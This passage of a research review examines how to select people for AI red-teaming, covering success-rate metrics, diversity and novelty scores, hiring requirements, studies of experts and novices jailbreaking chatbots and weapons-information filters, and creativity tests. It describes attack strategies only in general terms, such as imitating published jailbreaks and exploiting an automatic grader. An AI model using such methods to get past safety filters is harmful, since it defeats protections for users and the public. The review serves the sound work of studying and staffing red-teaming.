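| Examples of harm: included, absent | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm: included, absent | 15.1%, 18.7% |

All four properties had statistically significant effects, and the same patterns appeared when the researchers used a stronger model as the attacker. The evidence is strongest for how specifically the instructions described the harm, because the researchers varied that themselves. The examples and definitions were already in the five original texts, so their apparent effects might come from other differences between those texts. Typical differences between target models also changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.31, and typical differences between kinds of harm by about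 1.24.

If everyone in a study gets the same instructions, changing those instructions doesn't affect the correlation between success rates and test scores as long as every success rate rises or falls equally. But some people could benefit more than others. A list of examples might give weak red-teamers ideas that strong ones would have had anyway, which would narrow the differences the test is supposed to predict. We can't learn from an experiment with AI attackers whether this happens among people.

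### Counting distinct and novel failures

Only 11 of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed measured how varied the attacks were. A high success rate doesn't always come with high variety. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports on several AI models that each tried 100 times to break into the same computer system. One model fully succeeded in 85 percent of its runs. Another succeeded in only 56 percent but took 98 different routes, so it would be the better choice for finding as many weaknesses as possible.

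The simplest measure of range is the number of kinds of failure a person has found. *ASPIRE* (2026), which describes an automated red-teaming system, uses two indices that also reflect how evenly the findings are spread across those kinds. Normalised entropy is 0 when all findings are of one kind and 1 when every possible kind is equally common. The Gini-Simpson index is the probability that two findings drawn at random are of different kinds.

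Entropy and Gini-Simpson can rank the same two red-teamers differently. If a chatbot has four kinds of failure and each person has 20 successes, the first might have 14 of one kind and 2 of each of the others, while the second has 10 of each of two kinds. The first scores higher on entropy (0.68 to 0.50), which gives more weight to rare kinds. The second scores slightly higher on Gini-Simpson (0.50 to 0.48), which mostly penalises repetition of the most common kind. An employer who wants to know about every failure would prefer the first person. Any of these measures also requires someone to decide how to divide failures into kinds, and a finer division will give everyone a higher count.

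Researchers can measure how much attacks differ without drawing up categories by comparing their texts. *PersonaTeaming* includes a score based on how many words and phrases the attacks share, and also measures distances between numerical representations of their meaning. Both measures are easy to compute and consistent, but people can raise the word-and-phrase score just by changing their vocabulary. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) points out that attacks can be far apart by the second measure without differing in style or in the kind of harm they produce.

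To score a finding's novelty, it must be compared with what the developer already knows. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores novelty as distance from a set of starting examples and from attack patterns in public benchmarks. It reports novelty separately from severity, reproducibility and the number of distinct confirmed failures per unit of time. A finding that is missing from public benchmarks may still be in the developer's private records.

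Software can do part of the comparison. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) tested automated novelty measures on scientific papers, which pose a similar problem. Two of the measures detected copies and paraphrases almost perfectly. The same two scored only 0.66 and 0.53 out of 1 when a quarter of a paper's claims had already appeared across several other papers. If the same is true of red-team reports, software could remove the near-copies, but experts would still have to decide whether a differently worded report describes a known failure.

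Novel failures are also rare, and small counts are noisy even when the judging is perfect. Suppose red-teamers find an average of three each in three months, and their true rates have a standard deviation of one. If the findings arrive independently, chance adds a variance of three to the real variance of one, so the reliability is 0.25. A test that correlates 0.30 with the true rate would then correlate 0.15 with the observed count. After a full year at the same rates, the reliability would be 0.57 and the observed correlation about 0.23.

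## Professional background: group comparisons, case reports and interviews

Many employers already choose red-teamers by job history, which they can read before testing anyone, but there is little evidence on whether they should. Most exercises recruit people from a single background, or mix several backgrounds and publish one combined result. No published study appears to show that one profession is better at red-teaming than another. The available evidence suggests that people who know about earlier attacks succeed more often, though they may not find more novel failures. Subject knowledge seems to matter more for recognising a harmful answer than for obtaining one.

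### What employers ask for

*AI Red-Teamer* is a job advertisement from Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with people to train and test their models. Applicants needed red-teaming experience, which could be in AI, in cybersecurity or in probing for social harms such as harassment and disinformation. Mercor also wanted people who were curious, worked in a structured way and could explain risks to non-specialists. The optional specialties included penetration testing (breaking into computer systems with the owner's permission) and, under "creative probing", psychology, acting and writing.

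A later advertisement, Mercor's *AI Safety Red Teamer*, offers $70 to $84 an hour and has stricter formal requirements. Applicants need a degree and at least five years of professional experience, but neither has to be in computing. Mercor accepts degrees in journalism, psychology and biology, and counts investigative journalism as experience. Acting is no longer listed. Mercor also requires strong written communication and experience writing adversarial prompts or evaluating advanced models.

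The formal requirements would exclude some accomplished people. Of the 28 red-teamers in the interview study by Inie and colleagues, two had no education beyond high school and another had dropped out of community college. Mercor gives no evidence that people who meet its requirements find more failures than people who don't.

The company has closed the earlier advertisement, and its page now shows Mercor's *Data Analysis Expert*, an invitation to join a pool of data analysts. Applying takes about 20 minutes and involves submitting a CV and doing a short interview with an AI. Mercor gives less weight to where applicants trained than to whether someone has used their analyses to make a decision. The equivalent for a red-teamer would be a list of failures that a developer had confirmed and fixed.

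*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's test of filters that block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Applicants reported their experience of attacking AI models and answered open-ended written questions. Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, graded the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics. Anthropic received about 800 applications and invited 405 people, nearly all of them with high scores.

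Government bodies have used both performance and expertise to recruit red-teamers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* describes a US pilot open to any adult resident, although the organisers specifically invited security professionals, AI researchers, lawyers, ethicists and policymakers. Participants tried to make three chatbots misbehave, for example by getting a meal planner to give harmful advice about food. The organisers then picked a team for a later, in-person exercise from the 30 highest scorers, which amounts to hiring by work sample. The team still included people from many disciplines. The paper does not compare the scores of people from different backgrounds.

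In November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together experts in culture, languages and AI from nine Asian countries to look for stereotypes in four models, as part of its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*. IMDA (2025) describes AI red-teaming as an activity for "external subject matter experts". Choosing people for their knowledge makes sense for this task, because a skilled attacker from elsewhere could obtain an insulting stereotype about a local group without noticing it. It would make less sense for a task such as getting a chatbot to reveal a password.

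### How much a job title could predict

Suppose an employer wants to know whether to prefer security specialists. Being a specialist is a predictor with only two values, yes and no, but it still has a validity coefficient:

validity coefficient = d × √(p × (1 − p)) / √(1 + d² × p × (1 − p))

In this formula, d is the difference between the average performance of specialists and that of everyone else, measured in within-group standard deviations, and p is the share of applicants who are specialists.

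If specialists are better by half a standard deviation and make up half of the applicants, the coefficient is 0.24. If only one applicant in ten is a specialist, it falls to 0.15. The two groups' performance would also overlap a great deal. If performance follows a bell curve in each group, a randomly chosen specialist would beat a randomly chosen non-specialist about 64 percent of the time. An employer who rejected all non-specialists would turn away many people better than some of the specialists it hired.

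A gap of this size is easy to miss in a small study. Researchers would need about 64 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. With 46 in each group, the chance is about two in three.

### Experience of attacking language models

Anthropic's 2025 test seems useful for checking whether experience helps, because applicants chose one of three descriptions of themselves: new and looking to get started, part-time or hobbyist, or full-time bug-bounty hunter (someone who earns money by reporting security faults). Sharma and colleagues report that most of the people they invited had attacked language models before and that a "non-trivial proportion" were full-time bounty hunters. They show the exact distribution only in a chart.

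About 183 people took an active part, and 85 of their reports counted in the final analysis. The researchers give results for each report, each question and individual participants, but do not say how experienced the more successful participants were. The best participant obtained fully detailed answers to at most six of the ten target questions, but we don't know whether that person was a professional or a beginner.

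Anthropic's records could still be valuable because the company graded applicants' written answers before the test and measured the same people's success afterwards. The correlation between the two would probably be low even if the written questions worked well. Selecting applicants with high scores narrows the range of scores, and at least 98 active participants had no report that counted, which leaves little information for ranking them. The measure of success is also flawed, because when the researchers examined some of the highest-scoring reports, they found that participants had mostly exploited the automatic grading and that the answers were less useful than their scores implied.

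The closest thing to a direct comparison is Yu and colleagues' experiment with 92 people, which *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) reports in full. The researchers recruited participants through social media and word of mouth. They classed the 46 who rated their own knowledge of attacks at 5 or lower out of 10 as novices, and the other 46 as experts. All participants had to get the now-obsolete GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. Half of each group could use ChatGPT for help.

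Experts tended to do better on both of the study's measures: a participant's highest score in any attempt and their total over all attempts. Some novices failed every time. But the researchers show these differences only in charts and report no statistical test of them. They describe only one test, which compared people who had AI help with those who didn't, and the difference was not significant. Participants could try as often as they liked and stop whenever they wanted. More attempts tend to raise both measures, so experts could have scored higher just by trying more times.

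The two groups also worked differently. Of the 46 novices, 39 made the request in plain words at some point, usually at the start, and the model refused every time. Only 11 experts did this. Most experts imitated published attacks, while the novices' attacks were more varied. Novices found a pattern the researchers had not seen, and everyone who tried it succeeded at least once. The researchers suggest that novices were less influenced by examples they had already seen. The experts had the higher success rate, but an employer looking for novel failures might have preferred the novices.

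Similarly, in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), attacks assembled by experts succeeded more often than random combinations of the same components, but both exposed the same weak points.

The meaning of "expert" in *Don't Listen To Me* also matters for hiring. Few participants rated themselves 8 or higher. If the self-rating mainly measured familiarity with published attacks, a new employee might learn the same material in days, so an employer would gain little by selecting for it.

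### What successful red-teamers say about themselves

Inie and colleagues held their 28 interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. They first approached the people most active in online discussions of attacks on language models, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. The group included a penetration tester, machine learning engineers, professors, an artist, a game designer and someone who managed inventory at a cannabis farm. Eight had doctorates. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, and only four agreed to take part.

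The interviewers asked mainly what people did and why, so they learned only indirectly what makes someone good at red-teaming. Most interviewees attacked models because they were curious or enjoyed it. One described "a sort of a trance state of trial and error" that could last an hour or two. Many borrowed ideas freely from others online and were careful to give credit. The researchers use the term "alchemist mindset" for a willingness to combine things and see what happens without understanding why it works. One interviewee compared this to "hacking at something with a machete". Most kept no organised record of their attempts, although many thought they should.

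Creativity tests are supposed to measure something close to the curiosity and free experimentation described here, so they may be promising. But the study can't show whether these traits predict success, because it has no unsuccessful red-teamers to compare with the successful ones. Suppose 200 people attack chatbots as a hobby, 28 become successful, and 25 of those 28 are very curious. The table shows three possibilities for the other 172. All the figures are invented.

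| Very curious people among the 172 unsuccessful | Success rate of very curious people | Success rate of everyone else | Correlation between curiosity and success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 | 23% | 3% | 0.27 |
| 154 | 14% | 14% | 0.00 |
| 168 | 13% | 43% | -0.16 |

Interviews with the 28 successful people would be identical in all three rows. An employer should look for curiosity in the first row, but it makes no difference in the second and is a slight disadvantage in the third. The second row is quite plausible for a hobby, because people who aren't curious about chatbots rarely try to break them in their spare time.

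How the researchers recruited interviewees adds to the problem. They looked for people who were active in public, which favours those who like to post their results over those who report them privately to a developer. They also asked interviewees for more names, which tends to bring in acquaintances who may share the same ideas about what works. These choices were reasonable for their aim, which was to describe a new activity and its methods. They state that their approach is for developing a theory and cannot support statistical predictions.

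Nanna Inie, a co-author of the study, said in an interview with Dolan (2025), in *LLM red teamers*, that traditional cybersecurity experts had "very little advantage" when people began attacking language models. Inie argued that the work had become much closer to social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away information or access. Similarly, one professional red-teamer in the study was on a team that started with a methodical academic framework, then went "back to square one" and copied what people on Twitter were doing.

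Inie's remark deserves some weight because Inie had spoken to many skilled people in both groups. But it is an impression, since the study did not measure anyone's success rate, and it concerns the first months of public chatbots, when almost nobody had relevant experience. Feffer and colleagues found that red-teaming targets now range from chat windows to AI agents that testers reach through programming interfaces. Knowledge of computer security could help much more with such agents than it did with the chatbots of early 2023.

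People from different professions may find different kinds of failures, even if no profession finds more than another. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports, from interviews, that people's disciplines shaped their assumptions about red-teaming and how they went about it. This is a reason to build a team from several fields, but it doesn't help an employer choose between two applicants from the same field.

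### One winner's explanation

Prize-winners and members of winning teams can describe how they succeeded in detail that competition logs don't record. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published such an account by the winner of the prize for best single submission in a red-teaming challenge at DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas. Entrants had to show that a language model was less safe or less capable than its published documentation implied.

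The winner first looked for a single dangerous answer, and earned a smaller reward for finding one. After talking to an organiser, the winner realised that the top prize would go to a flaw that made the model unsuitable for a whole type of use. The winning report showed that the model gave legal advice that was often wrong, and that it described laws that did not exist. As a result, the model's documentation now includes a warning about professional advice.

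The winner credits an understanding of what kind of flaw the organisers wanted, a general knowledge of what language models can and can't do, and a sense of which failures could hurt people. None of these depends on a particular profession, and a short course could probably teach the first two. A trial task could test all three by asking applicants which of several failures matters most and why.

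The account also mentions factors that may have helped the winner succeed but that the winner doesn't list as reasons. The judges wrote that an early version had great potential but needed 20 different prompts instead of eight. The winner wrote twelve more and submitted again. Other entrants may have had equally good ideas but given up at eight prompts, or never spoken with an organiser. To find out, researchers would need similar accounts from people who didn't win.

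### Obtaining a harmful answer and recognising one

The DEF CON winner, who does not claim to be a lawyer, concluded that testing a model's legal advice properly takes lawyers. The winner's first approach, based on common legal misconceptions, required careful reading of every reply. The winner then switched to questions about invented laws, so any confident summary had to be false. This avoided the need for legal knowledge, but it works only for one kind of error. A person without legal training could easily miss a subtle mistake in a summary of a real law.

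Expertise in attacking a model is therefore different from the subject knowledge needed to judge its responses. *STAR* offers the best evidence that a person can have one without the other. In this Google DeepMind study, 225 red-teamers produced 8,360 conversations, many of which targeted a particular race or gender, and other participants judged the results, so the researchers could compare members of the targeted group with outsiders both as attackers and as judges.

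The two groups had similar success rates as attackers, but members of the targeted group were more likely to judge that the model had broken the rule. They did so in 45 percent of cases, compared with 39 percent for outsiders, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.01). The 39 percent figure is from the paper's table; the text has 30 percent. Most of the gap came from hate speech, where members found violations in 50 percent of cases and outsiders in 41 percent. For stereotypes the figures were 44 and 41 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

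Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and to apparently flattering stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when a user said something offensive and the model failed to challenge it. This suggests that members were not just stricter but noticed different things. No answer key exists for hate speech, so the results can't prove that members judged more accurately. The researchers argue that people's judgements about offence against their own group should carry more weight anyway. That is reasonable for hate speech, but for medical advice an employer would want to know who is right.

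*STAR* also used doctors and other medical professionals to judge conversations about medicine, and professional fact-checkers to judge those about public affairs. It does not report a comparison with lay judges in either case. It warns that specialists may find it harder to use their expertise when they have to follow detailed instructions, as the red-teamers in this study did. A study that gives everyone such instructions could therefore underestimate how useful expertise is.

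For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, a group that faces strong prejudice in South Korea. After a 20-minute introduction, the participants spent 45 minutes trying to get chatbots to express that prejudice. They made 82 attempts and rated 52 as successful, 14 as ambiguous and 16 as failures.

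That is a success rate of 63 percent, compared with about 35 percent for Anthropic's crowdworkers, who also rated themselves. But the comparison means very little, because the Korean participants chose their own target models, worked from suggested templates and looked for one specific kind of harm. The study also had no comparison group, such as graduates of prestigious universities in Seoul, doing the same task with the same models, so it can't show that experience of prejudice made people better at red-teaming.

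Kim and colleagues report a correlation of 0.49 between participants' sensitivity to bias and their number of successful attacks. With 20 people, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.77. Participants made only about four attempts each, so their individual scores are also unreliable. More fundamentally, participants judged their own results. Someone who is more sensitive to bias will call more replies harmful and so appear to be a better attacker, even if the replies are no different. Independent judges would need to rate the same conversations to separate the two explanations.

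The interviews in this study help explain what experience of prejudice contributes. One participant had heard from older students that parents in certain neighbourhoods wanted tutors only from prestigious universities, and built an attack around that situation, which an outsider might not have thought of. Participants also improved quickly after their first success, which suggests that they could learn how to attack within the session but already had their knowledge of prejudice when they arrived.

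The task can harm people chosen for this kind of knowledge. Participants reported much more distress after it than before, and they thought others regarded their group less favorably. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support, even though the researchers had already excluded seven applicants whose answers suggested a risk of trauma. An employer that recruits members of a targeted group to test for prejudice against that group would need similar precautions.

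Medicine would be a better field for comparing experts with lay people, because many answers are clearly right or wrong. *MedRiskEval* (2025) describes an exercise by Chang and colleagues in which 80 clinicians, trainees and engineers tested two older models with 376 cases based on clinical notes, and a workshop where clinicians and machine learning researchers tested medical models together. The paper gives no separate results for clinicians and engineers, and notes that both exercises took the perspective of experts. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which medical professionals identified clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked. That supports including clinicians, but doesn't show whether they asked better questions or were better at spotting bad answers.

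For example, a pharmacist and a security specialist might each have 100 conversations with a chatbot that gives advice about medicines.

| | Harmful replies obtained | Harmful replies the person recognises | Harmful replies recognised if the pharmacist reads every conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| Security specialist | 40 | 12 | 36 |

The pharmacist leads 18 to 12 if the employer counts only the failures that each person reports, but the security specialist leads 36 to 18 if the pharmacist reviews all the conversations. Both counts are correct, but they lead to opposite conclusions about which background predicts success. In this example, the employer would find the most failures by having the specialist attack and the pharmacist review the conversations.

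Anthropic's 2025 test largely removed the need for subject knowledge. Sharma and colleagues gave all participants the same ten questions, used a model to grade the answers against prepared lists of key points, and told participants which answers had passed. People with no training in chemistry or biology could therefore compete. An exercise like this can identify people who are good at getting past filters, but not people who would notice a dangerous answer missing from the lists.

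## Divergent thinking tests and what they predict

There is little evidence that job titles predict red-teaming skill, so an employer might prefer to test applicants directly. Divergent thinking tests are among the easiest to give, because anyone can take one in a few minutes without knowing anything about AI. Scores on these tests correlate with creative achievement at about 0.2, but no one has tested whether they predict red-teaming skill.

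### Red-teaming as creative problem solving

Players of the game Hacc-Man try to make a chatbot break its rules. Valentim and colleagues, who created the game, regard this as a new form of creative problem solving, which takes both varied ideas and judgement. They suggest that researchers could examine players' prompts for fluency (how many ideas a player has), variance (how much the ideas differ) and fixation (how often a player returns to the same idea). The game also has a clearer measure of success than most creative tasks, because software checks whether the chatbot has produced the forbidden answer.

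Varied ideas should help a red-teamer reach more kinds of failure. Suppose there are 50 ways to approach a shop's chatbot, and 5 of them expose a weakness. A red-teamer who tries 20 different approaches once each will find two weaknesses on average, while one who tries 4 approaches five times each will find 0.4. If each weakness appears in only one try in five, the averages fall to 0.40 and 0.27. Variety still helps, but much less, because repeating an approach can reveal a failure that a single try would miss. A red-teamer who notices that an approach partly works and keeps developing it might do better than either.

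Having ideas is only part of red-teaming. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the novices' attacks were more varied, but the experts tended to succeed more. Red-teamers also need persistence, which a test lasting a few minutes can hardly measure, and good judgement about which idea to pursue. *Divergent Thinking and Evaluative Skill* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2022) combined 20 studies with 3,019 participants and found a correlation of only 0.13 between divergent thinking and skill at judging how original or creative ideas are. This means that people who have many ideas are only slightly more likely than others to recognise the good ones.

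Even if red-teaming is creative problem solving, a divergent thinking test may not measure it. *Gender Differences in the Distribution of Creativity Scores* reports 18 correlations between scores on a divergent thinking test and a test of creative problem solving. Sixteen were not statistically significant, and the other two were 0.17 and 0.18.

### How the tests work and how researchers score them

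The most common test is the Alternative Uses Task, in which people list uses for everyday objects such as a brick or a paper clip. Olson, Nahas and colleagues (2021) used a typical version in *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity*. They gave students two minutes for each of five objects and asked them to list as many and as varied uses as they could.

The Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which the psychologist E. Paul Torrance developed in the 1960s, are longer and have two forms. In the verbal form, people answer open questions, for example by suggesting improvements to a toy. In the figural form, they turn incomplete shapes into drawings.

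Researchers usually calculate several scores from the same answers:

- Fluency is the number of distinct answers.
- Flexibility is the number of different categories among them. Tying up plastic bags and grouping wires are one category of use for a rubber band, but gripping a bottle is another.
- Originality is how rare the answers are among everyone who took the test.
- Elaboration, which the Torrance tests include, is the amount of detail.

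Flexibility resembles a count of the distinct failures a red-teamer finds, and originality resembles a novelty score for those findings. But a use for a brick counts as original if it is rare among test-takers, while a failure counts as novel only if it is new to the developer.

Originality is scored relative to the group, so the same answer can earn different scores in different groups. In the method Olson and colleagues used, an answer earns no points if more than 10 percent of the group gave it, one point for 3 to 10 percent, two points for 1 to 3 percent and three points for less than 1 percent. The table shows how many points an answer earns when only one person gives it.

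| People who took the test | Share who gave the answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 1 |
| 50 | 2% | 2 |
| 200 | 0.5% | 3 |

In a group of 20, no answer can earn more than one point, so an employer can't compare originality scores from a small hiring round with those from a large one. Scores also depend on when and where people take the test. For example, using a paper clip to open a smartphone's card slot was a rare answer about a decade before the study, but it had since become one of the most common.

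The number of answers affects originality scores too. If each answer has a 5 percent chance of being rare, a person who gives 4 answers has a 19 percent chance of at least one rare answer, and a person who gives 12 has a 46 percent chance. Adding up the points therefore rewards people for writing quickly. Averaging them has the opposite flaw, because a person who gives one rare answer and then stops scores higher than someone who gives five rare answers and five common ones. An employer could avoid both problems by asking everyone for the same number of answers.

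The students' flexibility and originality scores correlated at 0.77 to 0.90, so an employer who has one score learns little more from the other. Two raters agreed almost perfectly on fluency and flexibility but less on originality, where the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.64 to 0.89.

### The Divergent Association Task

Olson and colleagues designed the Divergent Association Task to avoid human raters and relative scores. People name ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible, and a program scores the first seven valid ones. The typical participant finishes in about a minute and a half.

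The program uses a language model called GloVe, which represents each word as a list of numbers. Computer scientists trained it on billions of web pages, so words that appear in similar contexts have similar lists. We can picture each list as an arrow. The distance between two words depends on the angle between their arrows:

distance = 100 × (1 − cosine of the angle)

Identical words have a distance of 0, and words whose arrows are at right angles have a distance of 100. The score is the average distance over all pairs of words. Seven words make 21 pairs, so the calculation below uses only four words, with distances from one of the paper's examples.

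| | Bag | Bee | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bee | 77 | | |
| Tree | 73 | 59 | |
| Shoes | 50 | 86 | 80 |
| Office | 81 | 90 | 78 |

The words "bag", "bee", "tree" and "shoes" form six pairs, with distances of 77, 73, 59, 50, 86 and 80, which average 70.8. "Bag" and "shoes" are close together, probably because many web pages mention both. Replacing "shoes" with "office" would change the last three distances, which are the ones involving "shoes", to 81, 90 and 78 and raise the average to 76.3.

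All seven of that person's words together (the five above, plus "burger" and "feast") scored 78, about average. A list of body parts scored 50. The list hippo, jumper, machinery, prickle, tickets, tomato and violin scored 95, which is very high.

The task is fairly reliable. When 50 people took it twice, two weeks apart, their scores correlated at 0.73. Earlier research on the Alternative Uses Task found correlations of 0.61 to 0.70 after a month, when people scored the answers. Everyone gives the same number of words, so writing quickly is not an advantage.

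Evidence that the task measures divergent thinking comes mostly from comparisons with the Alternative Uses Task. In a group of 141 students, scores correlated with flexibility at 0.34 and with originality at 0.32. The correlations rose to 0.51 and 0.50 when the researchers kept only the 57 students who seemed to have followed the instructions without using a strategy, such as naming objects in the room. An employer should expect correlations closer to the lower figures, since applicants have good reason to use a strategy. A second group of students had very similar results without this selection. In a later online study, scores correlated at only 0.13 with originality on a shortened Alternative Uses Task, probably because participants gave only one use for each of two objects.

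A person can do well on the task without having any useful ideas. Jay Olson, who led the study that introduced it, told Medical Xpress in *People who are more creative can think of ideas with greater 'distances'* (2021) that the task "measures only a sliver of one type of creativity." *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis* found that on a similar word task, the semantic distance between words correlated almost perfectly with people's ratings of novelty but only moderately with their ratings of creativity. The same problem could affect red-teaming, where a very strange message to a chatbot may achieve nothing.

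### Links with creative achievement

Researchers give conflicting accounts of how well divergent thinking tests predict achievement outside the test. *The Role of Semantic Associations as a Metacognitive Cue* cites studies that found "moderate to large correlations" between the Alternative Uses Task and real achievements in the arts and sciences. Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have found much smaller correlations. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) cites two of them. Kyung Hee Kim's, from 2008, found a correlation of about 0.22, and the more recent *Divergent Thinking and Creative Achievement*, by Said-Metwaly, Taylor and colleagues, found about 0.17.

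If achievement followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.17 would mean that a person in the top half on the test had about a 55 percent chance of being in the top half for achievement, compared with 50 percent if test scores and achievement were unrelated.

Said-Metwaly and colleagues included 70 studies with more than 14,700 participants, most of them schoolchildren or university students. In 58 of the studies, researchers measured achievement at about the same time as divergent thinking, so only 12 tested whether scores predict what people do later. All but two of the studies measured achievement with a questionnaire or checklist rather than an expert's rating. About half used the Creative Achievement Questionnaire, in which people report their own accomplishments in ten fields, which include music, inventions and cooking but not finding faults in AI models.

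The best-known studies of later achievement followed people who had taken the Torrance tests at school. In separate follow-ups, researchers traced 251 former pupils after 12 years, 211 after 22 years, 99 after 40 years and 60 after 50 years. In the 50-year follow-up, Runco and colleagues (2010) found that childhood scores correlated moderately with personal achievements but not with publicly recognised ones.

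Finding any relationship after 50 years is impressive, but these studies are weak evidence for hiring. Said-Metwaly and colleagues class all four groups as gifted, so range restriction may have lowered the correlations. The people who could still be found after decades may also have differed from those who couldn't. With only 60 people, a correlation of 0.20 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about -0.06 to 0.43.

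Employers also need to know whether the tests add anything to a test of general mental ability. *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking* (Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues, 2021) combined 849 correlations from 112 studies with 34,610 participants. The average correlation between intelligence and divergent thinking was 0.25, which partly reflects a correction for measurement error. Schapiro and colleagues report that the same analysis found an overlap as high as 0.37.

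Warne, Golightly and Black (2022), in *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests*, tried to determine whether intelligence tests and divergent thinking tests measure the same thing. They gave people both forms of the Torrance tests and an intelligence test, then compared the results with nine theoretical models chosen beforehand. None of the models fitted well, so the question remains open. According to *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential*, an increasingly influential view is that intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for creativity. If that is true, a test of general mental ability could help rule out weak applicants but would not identify the most creative of the others.

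Intelligence tests predict creative achievement about as well as divergent thinking tests do. *Creative thinking does not promote dishonesty* (Reis, Pfister and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.16 between intelligence and creative achievement, compared with 0.17 for divergent thinking. If scores on the two tests correlate at 0.25, the tests together would correlate with achievement at about 0.21. Adding a divergent thinking test to an intelligence test would therefore improve the prediction, but it would still be weak.

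There is even less evidence that the Divergent Association Task predicts real-world achievement. Olson and colleagues did not measure achievement and suggested that future studies should. If the task predicts achievement only because it overlaps with the Alternative Uses Task, we would expect a correlation of about 0.06 (0.34 × 0.17). The true correlation could be much higher or lower, because the task may measure something useful that the Alternative Uses Task does not.

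### Is creativity specific to a domain?

Critics of divergent thinking tests, such as the psychologist John Baer, argue that creativity is specific to a domain, so a person with original ideas for poems may have ordinary ideas about bridges. On this view, a test that asks for uses of bricks and paper clips measures creativity with those objects and misses most of what matters in real achievement. Schapiro and colleagues cite Baer as reporting correlations near zero between the Alternative Uses Task and creative achievement.

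Domain knowledge can affect even the answers people give on the test. Olson and colleagues point out that a bricklayer may list different uses for a brick than a lawyer would. If a red-teamer's ideas also depend on what they know about language models, a general test will miss much of the skill.

Defenders of the tests reply that we should expect small correlations, because achievement takes opportunity, training and motivation as well as the creative potential that divergent thinking indicates. The outcomes are often distant, and researchers measure them with error. *A Reliability Generalization Meta-Analysis of the Creative Achievement Questionnaire* (Yörük and Sen, 2022) found that the reported reliability of the most common measure varies from study to study. If the test and the measure of achievement both had a reliability of 0.70, an observed correlation of 0.17 would correspond to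 a true correlation of 0.24. If the reliability of the achievement measure were 0.50 instead, the true correlation would be 0.29.

A 2015 meta-analysis by da Costa and colleagues, cited in *Has the creativity of large-language models peaked?* (Haase, Hanel and Pokutta, 2025), compared several individual differences and found that divergent thinking had the strongest correlation with creativity, at 0.27. Divergent thinking tests are weak predictors, but using them could still be reasonable if they cost almost nothing and the alternatives are no better.

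The delay between test and achievement can't fully explain the weak correlations, though the defenders are right about measurement error. Olson and colleagues gave about 350 people four short problems in the same session as the Divergent Association Task. The problems had correct answers, so success did not depend on opportunity or reputation. Scores on the task correlated only 0.16 with the number of correct answers. Four problems make a very unreliable measure, so the true correlation is probably higher. But the weak correlations in *Gender Differences in the Distribution of Creativity Scores* also come from two tests, not from achievements decades later.

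Evidence from working professionals is scarce. *Creativity in the Advertisement Domain* reports on 69 people in advertising, where employers explicitly want new ideas. Their creative achievement correlated at 0.35 with fluency and -0.009 with originality. The small sample leaves a confidence interval of about -0.25 to 0.23 for originality, so a modest relationship is still possible. Achievement at one point in a career may also reflect how much work a person has produced, which would favour people with many ideas over people with rare ones. If the same pattern held in red-teaming, the tests could identify people who make many attempts but not people who find novel failures.

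The Consensual Assessment Technique is a better way to measure creativity in a particular domain. People make something, such as a story or a picture, and experts in the field rate it. *Relationships among creativity indices* describes this method as slow and demanding but valid. A version for red-teaming might ask applicants to list ways a shop's chatbot could harm a customer, and experienced red-teamers would rate the lists. If Baer is right, these ratings should predict performance better than a test that asks for uses for a brick. Even if Baer is wrong, the ratings would reflect knowledge and judgement, which the job also requires. But an applicant who thinks of many possible failures may still be unable to cause any of them, so a list can't replace a trial task.

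### Tests of malevolent creativity

Tests of malevolent creativity are closer in content to red-teaming. Malevolent creativity is the use of original ideas to harm others or gain at their expense. Reis and colleagues give the example of criminals who plan elaborate robberies. Psychologists measure it with questionnaires about how often people think of new ways to trick or hurt others, and with tasks in which people invent ways to take revenge on someone who treated them unfairly.

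Revenge tasks resemble red-teaming in that people have to imagine how something could go wrong and who could cause it. But the tasks probably also measure anger and willingness to hurt people, neither of which a red-teamer needs. An employer who selected people for high scores might therefore hire vindictive people rather than good red-teamers.

Like other creativity tests, these appear to have no published results for red-teamers. Questionnaires are particularly hard to evaluate because they ask about past behaviour. If people who report many harmful tricks on one questionnaire also report them on another, their answers are consistent, but this doesn't show that the scores predict what they will do.

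Researchers have also studied whether creative people are more dishonest. Five experiments suggested that they are and that a creative frame of mind makes people cheat more. A later study seemed to support this, but the journal retracted it because the results were fraudulent.

Reis and colleagues looked for a link between creativity and dishonesty in 450 adults. Each participant thought of a number from 1 to 8, then saw a random number on a screen and reported whether the two matched. A match earned £0.50, and nobody could check whether the participant was lying. Participants then spent about ten minutes listing uses for objects, solving word puzzles or sorting labels by a simple rule, and played the game again. Chance alone would produce matches 12.5 percent of the time. Participants reported them about a quarter of the time in the first round and nearly half the time in the second, which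 means that many of them lied. Dishonesty rose by a similar amount whichever task they had done, and scores on the Divergent Association Task did not predict it.

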